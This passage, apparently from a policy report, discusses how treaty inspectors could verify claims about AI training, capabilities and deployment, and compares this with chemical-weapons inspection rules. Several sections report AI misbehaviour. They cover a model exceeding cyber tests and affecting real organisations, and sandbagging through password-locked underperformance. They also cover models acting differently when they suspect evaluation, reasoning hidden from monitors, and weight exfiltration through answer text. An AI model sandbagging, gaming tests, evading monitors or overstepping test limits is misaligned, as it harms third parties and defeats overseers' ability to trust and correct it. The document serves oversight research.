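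Developers could start keeping the evidence before anyone builds a trusted cluster. Shavit suggested that responsible companies voluntarily publish hashes of their training transcripts. A hash handed over years later can't show what the files contained during training, so any run will be harder to check if the developer didn't share a hash at the time.

Storing checkpoints costs little compared with training. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model might take up 10 terabytes, 2 for the weights and 8 for the optimiser's stored values. Hard drives for two hundred of them would cost about €36,000 at the price in the fingerprinting paper. Protecting the checkpoints would probably cost more than storing them, because each late one is another nearly finished model that someone could steal.

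## What must an inspector see to check a claim about a model's capability?

Governments limit training compute because they worry about what the resulting model could do. An inspector can examine that more directly by testing the model. The simplest tests reveal very few of the developer's secrets. How much more the inspector needs to see depends mainly on whether the aim is to show that a model has a capability or lacks one.

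### Why absence is harder to show

One success, such as a working attack on a piece of software, proves that a model has an ability, even if many earlier attempts failed. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the cause could also be chance, a poor prompt, a safeguard, or a developer who trained the model to fail.

Chance is the easiest of these to deal with. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 0.5% of attempts. A tester who makes 300 attempts has a 22% chance of seeing only failures, while a user who makes 1,000 has a more than 99% chance of at least one success. The tester can reduce this risk by making more attempts, but the result will apply only to the prompts and tools used in the test.

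Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. It includes writing good prompts, giving the model suitable tools and letting it work for long enough. A tester who does this badly will make a model look safer than it is. Scher and Thiergart point out that someone may also discover a better technique after the test. A model that passed in March could therefore be dangerous in June with the same weights.

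With more access, an inspector can rule out more alternative explanations for a failure. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the possible levels of access. Black-box access means sending the model questions and reading its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal signals or permission to train it further, and white-box access gives full access to the model's internals.

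### Questions and answers

With the most basic access, the model stays on the developer's computers, and the inspector only sends it questions and reads the answers. This is enough to prove that the model has an ability or to confirm its score on an agreed test. It reveals none of the six secrets directly, although someone with enough answers could use them for distillation.

If the inspector can test only the public product, safeguards may hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics. Any warning would also come after the public had access. Several developers therefore let outsiders test models before release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

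These testers often have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most models. With three weeks or less, testers can usually find obvious problems but can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. A longer test may delay the release, and the developer may change the model before the test ends.

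A developer could do most of the testing itself. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol for checking a claimed average score. Detecting an error of one percentage point requires the developer to grade on the order of 10,000 answers and the auditor only about 100, ignoring constant factors. This would help when experts have to grade each answer by hand. But the developer sees the questions when it runs the tests, so the method is unsuitable for secret tests.

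### Visible reasoning and adjustable safeguards

An evaluator who can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers may be able to tell whether the model couldn't do a task or declined to. The developer can also switch off the filters around the model, or supply a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. A failure is then better evidence that the model lacks the ability.

AISI has had this kind of access. In 2026 it tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with the usual cyber safeguards disabled, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

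AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A treaty inspectorate would need similar precautions. A model without safeguards doesn't reveal its training recipe, but an inspector could misuse the model, and test records would show attackers which safeguards matter.

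Outside evaluators have also received other kinds of evidence, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The statement reveals very little, but a treaty inspector would need some way to check it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a METR report on capabilities in Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic also assembled records of its own tests to share with METR in August 2026. While doing so, it found records that an earlier search for break-ins had missed, including those of a fourth incident in which a model had entered a real company's systems (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Preparing evidence for an outsider can therefore turn up things the developer didn't know.

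But reasoning text is becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

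The reasoning that does appear can be wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated repeats of the Mythos 5 incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its human targets were part of a simulation. An inspector should treat such text as a clue that needs checking.

### Token probabilities and fine-tuning

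A developer can let evaluators see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose the correct answer to a dangerous question is five tokens long and the model gives each token a 10% probability. The whole answer has a probability of one in 100,000. Somebody who only reads answers would need 100,000 attempts, on average, to see it once, but an evaluator with the probabilities can calculate how likely it is in one pass.

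These numbers can also reveal part of the architecture. A network's last step might turn a list of 12,000 numbers into scores for 200,000 tokens. The scores can then vary in only 12,000 independent ways, so someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the network's width. Charnock and colleagues cite research on this type of attack. An approved machine could prevent it by reporting only the probability of the dangerous answer.

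Fine-tuning is more useful against a developer that has trained its model to underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another tried to identify which were sandbagging. Two of the models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the first team had given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the second team.

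The investigators first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal signals. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. The sandbaggers were hardest to catch when the first team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers.

The investigators then had up to 80 more hours and could train the models. They still classified only two of the five correctly. A single correct example from the relevant test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers, but some honest models improved as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

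For a treaty, restoring the hidden ability may matter more than identifying the cheat. If a model becomes dangerous after seeing one example, a government has reason to restrict it whether or not anyone trained it to hide the ability. The experiment also fits a treaty's situation fairly well, because a dishonest state could do everything the first team did. But it was small, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for other reasons. Examples from different tests did not restore the ability, so an inspector would need a correct example of the dangerous task itself.

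Fine-tuning doesn't require the weights to leave the developer. Customers could already fine-tune GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. But an inspector who uploads examples to the developer's own service reveals what is being tested. To avoid this, the examples and the weights would have to be loaded onto an approved machine, which could delete the fine-tuned model afterwards.

### Access to the weights

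White-box access lets evaluators watch and change the signals inside the network and design their own training methods. It gives the strongest support for a claim that an ability is absent, because it allows tests that no set of questions can replace, but it isn't conclusive. In the sandbagging contest, a detector that read internal signals correctly flagged one of the dishonest models but also raised false alarms over the odd habits.

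If the inspector receives the file, this access exposes both the weights and the architecture. Evaluators can do some of the same work through an interface, or on the developer's premises, without taking a copy. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that some evaluators get direct access for high-stakes tests, but usually only those with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of frontier weights just to keep its test questions secret. Giving the file to inspectors from a rival state would go far beyond current practice.

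### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). In another example from the report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning.

The 96% figure measures how often the possibility came up, but not how often it changed what the model did. Anthropic has looked for that connection in the model's internal signals. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that an automated judge linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether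 the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an incentive to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

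Both of these results concern conduct, and a model that cheats less during a test isn't necessarily hiding an ability. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's December 2025 trends report found that models could underperform when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes.

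An inspector can make tests more realistic, but a treaty inspection would be hard to disguise from the model if it always used the same secured computers and the same style of question. An inspector who wants to show that a model lacks an ability therefore has another reason to ask for fine-tuning. Training on a correct example may bring out the ability even if nobody can tell whether the model recognised the test.

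### Is it the right model?

A developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses, but this matters only when the test finds no dangerous ability. If the test finds one, the developer has gained nothing by swapping models, so the inspector can act on the result without much proof that the submitted model is the one in use.

If the model passes, the inspector can compare the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the model in use. A trusted cluster could also connect the tested model to a declared training run by re-executing the end of the training. This would require most of the training recipe, which the capability test itself doesn't need.

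Requiring matching hashes would also cause trouble for honest developers. Scher and Thiergart note that companies often change a model between the outside tests and its release, after which the hashes no longer match. Compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run also changes the hash. A developer could do this inside the approved machine, which would then record both hashes. For larger changes, Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure record of every version, so that inspectors could put an upper bound on how much the released model differed from the tested one. A rough alternative is to repeat the test questions on the public service and see whether the scores agree.

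None of this reveals a second, more capable model that the developer never submitted. Intelligence agencies might notice that model's effects on an economy or an army, but it would be harder to detect if a state used it only for AI research or hacking.

Proving which model was tested also doesn't show that the test was good. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes this distinction for a system that scores research proposals. A signed statement from a protected chip can show that the declared model and scoring rules processed the original document, but not that the score was fair.

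### The inspector's own secrets

A developer that knew the test questions in advance could train its model to fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this risk as a reason to hide the test. Questions can also leak by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test material in the training of roughly half of 31 models. If an inspector sends questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can see them, and the inspector has to trust the developer not to keep them.

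Trask and colleagues tested a commercial model without showing the evaluator its weights or showing the developer the test questions. They used a trusted execution environment on an Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud. Google supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks, supplied private safety questions. Each side checked a signed hash of the software before sending anything, and the evaluator received overall scores. Singapore's AI safety institute also ran its own private questions on the same model.

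Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code, which makes it hard for each to know that the other's code won't copy secrets out. The proposed solution is to let the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside. This partly addresses the worry that one side could use a secret test to steal the other's training secrets, although the test scores could still reveal a little information.

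The pilot doesn't show that the method would work between rival states. The method's security depends on the cloud provider and the chipmaker not working together against a user. Google owned both the cloud and the model, so the evaluators relied on the chipmakers. The pilot was also small by frontier standards. The 2-terabyte weights file in the earlier example would fill the memory of 25 H100s.

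Some test material is classified because a good question about nuclear weapons, or its correct answer, may contain a government's secrets. That government couldn't show the material to a foreign developer or to an inspectorate with foreign staff. It could load the questions into the machine and have a program grade the answers there. Any human graders would have to be the government's own cleared experts, and the other side would have to trust their marks. Inspectors could instead use unclassified tasks that require similar skills, though a pass would be weaker evidence.

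### Does anyone need to see the training data?

A capability test measures what a model can do, regardless of where it learned to do it, so the inspector doesn't need to see the training data. But if a treaty prohibits training on certain material, such as particular biological sequences, testing the finished model isn't enough. The model might have been trained on the material and learned little from it, or acquired the same ability from permitted sources, so an approved machine has to search the data.

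Evaluators still find information about training data useful because it helps them decide where to look. Charnock and colleagues set out three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, the developer lists the topics and websites it excluded and the sensitive topics it included. The middle level adds the proportion of potentially dangerous material and an estimate of how much got past the filters. At the highest level, the developer gives the composition of the whole dataset and explains how it selected, filtered and generated the material, which reveals most of the data mixture.

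The lowest level should be enough to plan most capability tests. If the inspector needs to know whether a filter worked, a machine could search the dataset for agreed material and report only the number of matches. It could also search for the secret test questions, to check whether the developer had trained on them.

### Can a treaty rest on these tests?

Scher and Thiergart doubt that evaluation is good enough to give states strong guarantees, even with secure hardware. Evaluators don't always know which abilities to look for, and some dangers arise only when a model interacts with the world. They also think it may be impossible to prove that testers have brought out everything a sufficiently advanced model can do. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

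The trend since then has been unfavourable. In May 2026, AISI used 25 expert interviews to describe how pre-release audits and other oversight might get worse (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces the study). By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties they tracked were declining, some faster than they had expected.

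MIRI replies that an agreement to slow development might let evaluation catch up. That is plausible, because testers with years to study the same generation of models could find better elicitation techniques and repeat their work. But the slowdown would have to come first, and something other than capability tests would have to enforce it. Limits on compute could do that, since inspectors can check them without understanding the model.

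The objection is also much stronger against using today's tests to lift a restriction than against using them to add one. A treaty could restrict any model that shows a dangerous ability, including after modest fine-tuning, and rely on a positive result with some confidence. Letting a developer exceed a compute limit because its model had passed would be much riskier, and today's tests are too weak to justify it.

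### The six secrets under a capability claim

An inspector can prove that a model has an ability without access to the developer's files. Arguing that the model lacks an ability requires the weights, but a machine can read them in the inspector's place. The table applies if the fine-tuning and the secret questions both go into that machine. Any test before release reveals a little about the compute schedule, because a request for 20 business days of testing suggests that a launch is about a month away.

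| Secret | Proving that an ability is present | Arguing that an ability is absent | Also linking the model to its training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not touched | Read only by an approved machine | Read only by an approved machine, including earlier checkpoints |
| Data mixture | Not touched | Excluded and sensitive topics declared | Samples read only by an approved machine |
| Training code | Not touched | Not touched if a standard fine-tuning program works | Read only by an approved machine |
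| Hyperparameters | Not touched | Not touched, unless the machine needs the developer's settings to fine-tune well | Read only by an approved machine |
| Architecture | Not touched | Read only by an approved machine, but could leak in part through token probabilities | Read only by an approved machine |
| Compute schedule | Approximate release date revealed by a test before release | The same | Dates of the run declared |

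## What must an inspector see to check a claim about deployment?

Even after a model passes its capability tests, the developer can cause harm by running a different model for its customers or switching off the agreed safeguards. A claim about deployment combines four statements, which an inspector can check separately.

| The developer's statement | Smallest observation that would settle it | What the check could expose |
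|---|---|---|
| The service runs the registered model | An approved machine reproduces a random sample of logged answers from the registered weights | Serving software, customers' data |
| Copies of the weights exist only at listed sites | For one site, a record that too little data left to carry the weights. For all copies, no single observation is enough | Where the weights are |
| The agreed safeguards are on | The registered filters make the same decisions on the sample as the log records | Filter settings |
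| Use stays below an agreed amount | One count of tokens or chip-hours, compared with the limit | Revenue, serving efficiency |

### Tying answers to a registered model

An inspector could send prompts to the public service and judge whether the answers resemble the registered model's. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), methods that rely only on output behaviour or style often work poorly against realistic model substitutions. The developer's own logs allow a much stricter test.

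A model gives every candidate for the next token a score. In most modern systems, the software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a short value that always generates the same sequence. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the model should have produced.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a verification method. A trusted computer runs the logged prompt and answer through the model and measures how far each token was from the one the seed should have selected. Because the computer already has the whole answer, it can process all the tokens in parallel, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating them. Checking 1% of a service's answers would therefore need about 0.2% to 0.3% as much computing as the service itself.

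The rounding differences that complicate re-executed training also affect a model's answers, even when the developer is honest. The order of a server's calculations, and so the rounding, depends partly on how many other requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no random choice, produced 80 different answers. Rounding matters most when two tokens nearly tie. If their totals are 7.310 and 7.309, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order.

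Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured these honest mismatches on four open-weight models. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, but 41% to 87% of complete answers contained at least one difference. An inspectorate that treated any mismatch as a violation would accuse almost everyone, so it has to consider the number and size of the mismatches. The normal level varies so much that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues recommend calibrating the check separately for each deployment.

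Using this method, Karvonen and colleagues could tell within 300 tokens when an operator had compressed the weights to four bits per parameter. The check scored above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The largest model tested had about 30 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for frontier models.

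The checks were most sensitive when the verifier used the same type of chip, software and division of work as the operator. When the researchers pooled results from different chips, the check missed a small change in the randomness of one model's answers. A developer that wants few false alarms therefore has to put its serving setup on the approved machine, and that setup contains many of the methods that make its service cheap to run. If the developer keeps the setup private, the inspectorate has to accept a wider tolerance.

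Rerunning the model also requires the weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid handing them over, but it takes a lot of computation and requires converting the model, so replaying a sample inside an approved machine looks more practical for now. Replaying covers only logged requests, so the inspectorate would still need the traffic records described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* to find requests that the developer left out of the log.

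### Registries and approved lists

A claim that a service runs "the registered model" requires a register. Each entry could consist of the model's test results, the safeguards it must run with and a hash commitment to its weights. The hash reveals nothing about the weights. But if a developer registered a model in October and launched nothing, anyone who could read the register would know from the entry's date that the developer had an unreleased model. The inspectorate could keep the entries to itself and tell member states only whether each service had passed.

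A stricter treaty could restrict chips to a fixed list of models. Harack and colleagues discuss chips that need a licence to run a particular model, although no reliable licensing system for chips exists yet. Control of the licences would be contentious, because a government that issued its own could leave the treaty and keep all its chips working, but if the other side issued them, it could shut down that government's AI services. The parties could divide control cryptographically so that several of them had to approve each licence. If approval had to be unanimous, though, any one party could block every new licence, and so could an attacker who destroyed one party's key.

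A fixed list would suit a data centre that only serves customers but would work poorly for research, where a single training run produces new weights at every step and staff may want to try many versions.

### One data centre and every copy

At a single data centre, inspectors can seal the doors and cap outgoing traffic, but answers must still go out to customers. An attacker who controlled a server could hide pieces of the model's weights in the wording of those answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimate that replaying answers would increase the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model this way from about a day to more than 200 days. The sample of answers used to identify the model therefore also helps to show that its weights have stayed in the building.

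Inspecting a model's weights can't show that no copy exists elsewhere. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who examines the original learns nothing about backups, copies at cloud companies or a drive removed before monitoring began. Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring a deployed model requires knowing about all of its inference. They suggest keeping the weights inside one data centre with strong security and watching that data centre closely. This works only if the security is in place when training produces the weights. It would also be awkward for a developer that serves customers from several continents, because every extra site would need the same protection and someone could make an unrecorded copy during any transfer.

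A hidden copy also needs very little hardware. The 2-terabyte model in the earlier examples fits in the memory of 25 H100s, or about one in 800,000 of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the 25 together would need more than three years to reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10^24 FLOP. Methods designed to catch large training runs would probably miss them.

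How much uncertainty about hidden copies matters depends on the treaty's purpose. A rule about mass deployment could tolerate some, because twenty-five chips can't serve millions of people. But that uncertainty would be unacceptable in a rule meant to keep a dangerous model away from a small military or hacking unit.

### Safeguards that are on and safeguards that work

Replaying real requests avoids the problem of operators recognising test questions. The approved machine runs the registered filter on a sample from the log and compares its decisions with the recorded ones. The inspectorate learns whether the filter was on without anyone reading its settings or the customers' prompts. Keeping the settings private protects the public as well as the developer, because an attacker who knew the score at which the filter blocks a request could keep rewriting the request until it scored below it.

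To find out whether a safeguard works, skilled people must try to defeat it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their filters. The testers found several weaknesses, including ways to disguise requests with ciphers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new vulnerabilities.

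A list of the filter's weaknesses would be at least as useful to an attacker as its settings. A government might let its own experts test the filter and give foreign inspectors only the machine's confirmation that the filter is on. The other side would then have to take the experts' word that the filter is effective.

### What usage figures reveal

Suppose a developer declares that it served 10 trillion tokens in a month, using 7.2 million chip-hours. If it charges $5 per million tokens, its revenue was about $50 million. If a chip costs $3 an hour, serving the tokens cost $21.6 million, or $2.16 per million. A rival would learn how much the developer sells and how far the developer could cut its prices. The rival could also compare the developer's 1.4 million tokens per chip-hour with its own figure and see whether better serving methods existed.

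Most of this comes from having both the token count and the chip-hours. A treaty could set its limit in either unit and require only that number. Chip-hours are the easier choice, because inspectors may already be counting them for a compute limit and can use power readings to help separate inference from training.

### Models that only the developer uses

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees use such models to write code, design experiments and analyse results. Internal models often run with fewer safeguards than public ones, and some are "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Internal models may also have permissions that customers' chatbots lack, such as access to the company's code or the ability to start training runs.

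Developers' most capable models are usually available only internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources also described a debate about whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If developers did keep their frontier models in-house, a treaty that checked only public services would miss the models that mattered most.

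When a company releases a model, customers, researchers and competitors all test it. Internal use produces no such test results, so a regulator may not know which questions to ask. A proposed US federal law examined by Kwon and Casper would let officials request code, data and weights, but its enforcement powers would apply only once a company released the system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use and require quarterly summaries. However, neither defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before the rules apply, and neither provides for independent verification.

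Developers' answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) ranged from finishing outside safety tests before broad internal use to finishing them afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that it has more work to do to extend some of its safety practices fully to internal deployments.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what share of internal inference runs on these models, which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Any of these disclosures could help a rival. As with training declarations, a change in how the company divides its computing could reveal a new pretraining run, and a list of tasks could show which parts of AI research the company has learned to automate. Charnock and colleagues also worry that competitors could speed up their own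 research if they learned of a large shift towards internal use, which would defeat the purpose of many treaties.

They would publish only general summaries and give the details to regulators or to outside auditors bound by nondisclosure agreements. Maheshwari and colleagues similarly intend their indicators of insider threats mainly for regulators. These arrangements assume the developer can trust the recipient. Under a treaty with a rival state, a range or a yes-or-no answer would be safer than an exact share.

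Checking logs is also riskier here than for a public service, because researchers' prompts contain the developer's own secrets rather than customers'. An engineer who asks the model to fix a fault in the training code will probably paste in some of the code, and another might ask it to compare two data mixtures. A random sample of internal logs could include details from any part of the training recipe. An approved machine can replay the sample without showing it to anyone, but a person investigating a mismatch might have to read it. The machine should therefore test more tokens from doubtful cases before anyone opens the text.

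A workable rule might require developers to register any model that exceeds a set number of inference chip-hours in a month or has permission to change training code, whether or not customers use it. Inspectors could then use chip-hour accounts to check whether the developer had enough spare capacity to run an unregistered model at large scale. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can modify internal systems continuously, so a hash could be out of date within a day. The developer's software could submit new hashes automatically, and the treaty could require new tests only after a certain amount of further training.

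Harack and colleagues suggest that parties could agree to verify inference only after a delay. This would protect a developer's current plans, but it is dangerous for a model that does AI research, because during a delay of six months, for example, an unapproved model could help build its successor.

Employees may be the best source of evidence about internal use. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their verification methods, and a developer would find it hard to stop hundreds of people who work with a model every day from talking about it. An interviewer could ask employees which models they used last week without asking what they used them for.

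### The six secrets under a deployment claim

Safeguard settings and serving software are not among the six kinds of secret, and both can stay inside the approved machine. The levels below assume that the inspectorate checks answers by replaying them.

| Secret | Public service | Keeping copies at listed sites | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Read only by an approved machine | Identified by a hash commitment, with file size and locations declared | Read only by an approved machine |
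| Data mixture | Not touched | Not touched | Read only by an approved machine where it appears in staff prompts |
| Training code | Not touched | Not touched | The same |
| Hyperparameters | Not touched | Not touched | The same |
| Architecture | Read only by an approved machine | Not touched, though file size hints at the number of parameters | Read only by an approved machine |
| Compute schedule | Chip-hours used for serving declared | Sites declared | Internal share declared as a range, with new registrations hinting at future releases |

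## How do chemical and nuclear inspections class business secrets?

International inspectors have been visiting chemical plants since 1997 and civilian nuclear sites for longer. Many of these sites belong to companies with secrets, so negotiators wrote rules about what inspectors could see, take away and repeat. An AI inspectorate could borrow a lot from those rules. The rules work best when an inspector can measure what enters and leaves a process without seeing the process itself, which is possible when checking some claims about AI but not others.

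### What a chemical inspector may ask for

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but many companies make or use chemicals that a government could turn into weapons. States declare what these companies' plants do, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, governs how inspectors handle what they learn.

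Inspectors may request only the information they need for their task. If they see something unrelated to compliance, they must not record it, and their report may contain only relevant facts. They must also take as little confidential information off site as possible. Photographs, site plans and other papers that they need only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there.

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, but the annex doesn't restrict whom they work for next. The OPCW must also give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state's facilities.

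When possible, the OPCW stores information in a form that doesn't identify the plant. The same practice would give AI developers much less protection, because so few companies train frontier models that a rival could probably identify the developer from the size and date of the training run.

### The three classes

In its confidentiality policy, the OPCW (2017) classifies information by how much a leak could harm the owner and how much advantage it could give someone else.

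| Class | Harm from a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Some harm to the interests of a state or company, or to the treaty | General reports on verification, routine correspondence |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished information about production processes, general cost information, inspection reports |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage | Process flow diagrams, process settings, chemical samples and their analysis, detailed customer lists |

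The state that supplies the information chooses the class. It can't use a high classification to conceal a violation or to avoid demonstrating compliance.

The class also doesn't decide who receives the information. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW routinely gives member states one another's declarations, which they must protect according to class. An AI treaty that copied this rule would send a developer's exact training compute to its competitors' governments, whereas the EU gives national regulators only a range.

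The classes are also designed for information that a person has read or collected. The most sensitive documents can stay at the plant, and inspectors who read them there must treat them as at least Highly Protected. This works fairly well for a process diagram with hundreds of valves, but not for a training trick short enough to remember. An AI inspectorate would need a class above Highly Protected, for material that only an approved machine may read.

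### Facility agreements and managed access

The state and the OPCW settle many of these questions in a facility agreement before inspectors arrive. They agree which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read, how they will take samples and where confidential papers will stay. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title requires these agreements to list which areas, equipment, computers and data are open to inspection and which are closed. The plant's owner can help prepare for the negotiations and can usually observe them.

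AI developers could use similar agreements, but these would need to be revised often because a list of open and closed systems could be out of date by the next visit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons haven't changed much, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

The convention relies on managed access for challenge inspections, which are surprise inspections that one member state can demand at a site in another. Under this system, the treaty's Verification Annex lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host can also limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals, and ask inspectors to choose a random selection of buildings instead of entering them all. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable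 effort to show compliance in some other way.

Some of these methods would transfer well to AI inspections. A test that reports only whether a banned chemical is present is similar to an approved machine that searches a dataset and outputs only "yes" or "no". Choosing buildings at random is similar to choosing random segments of a training run to rerun. But logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of most AI inspections, because the computers hold what the inspector came to check.

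Hostile states also have little experience of managed access with each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to call challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an AI inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation.

### What US law treats as a business secret

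The United States protects companies' confidential information during chemical inspections under *Confidential Business Information*, a regulation from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The regulation covers financial, pricing and research data, chemical structures, plant designs, operating methods and other trade secrets. It also covers any input or result that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals at a plant.

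This definition includes some of the quantities that inspectors come to check, so classing something as confidential business information doesn't keep it from the inspectorate. The label exempts the information from freedom of information requests, unless the government decides that disclosure is in the national interest, and determines how officials mark and handle it. An AI law could likewise treat a training compute figure as confidential and still require the developer to declare it.

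BIS identifies in advance which fields on its forms contain confidential information. A company that wants to protect anything else must identify it and explain how disclosing it would probably harm the company's competitive position. Judge Bernal wanted a similar level of detail from xAI when it claimed that its datasets were trade secrets. During a visit, companies can hide confidential items that the accompanying US officials consider unnecessary for the inspection.

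The U.S. Code puts further limits on the inspectors:

- They can't examine financial, pricing, research or patent data unless the convention requires it.
- An FBI agent accompanies each team, except at sites where the government destroys chemical weapons.
- Staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not come along.
- No sample collected in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory for analysis.
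- The president can object to an inspector who would pose a risk to national security or the country's economic well-being, and no court can review the decision.

An AI treaty could adapt several of these rules. Keeping domestic regulators out of inspections would reassure a developer worried about copyright claims, since an inspection of its training data couldn't also be used to gather evidence. The rule on samples would become a requirement to keep the weights and any trusted cluster in the country.

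### Who pays for a leak?

Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable if its staff leak a company's secret. The director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution, but neither step compensates the company.

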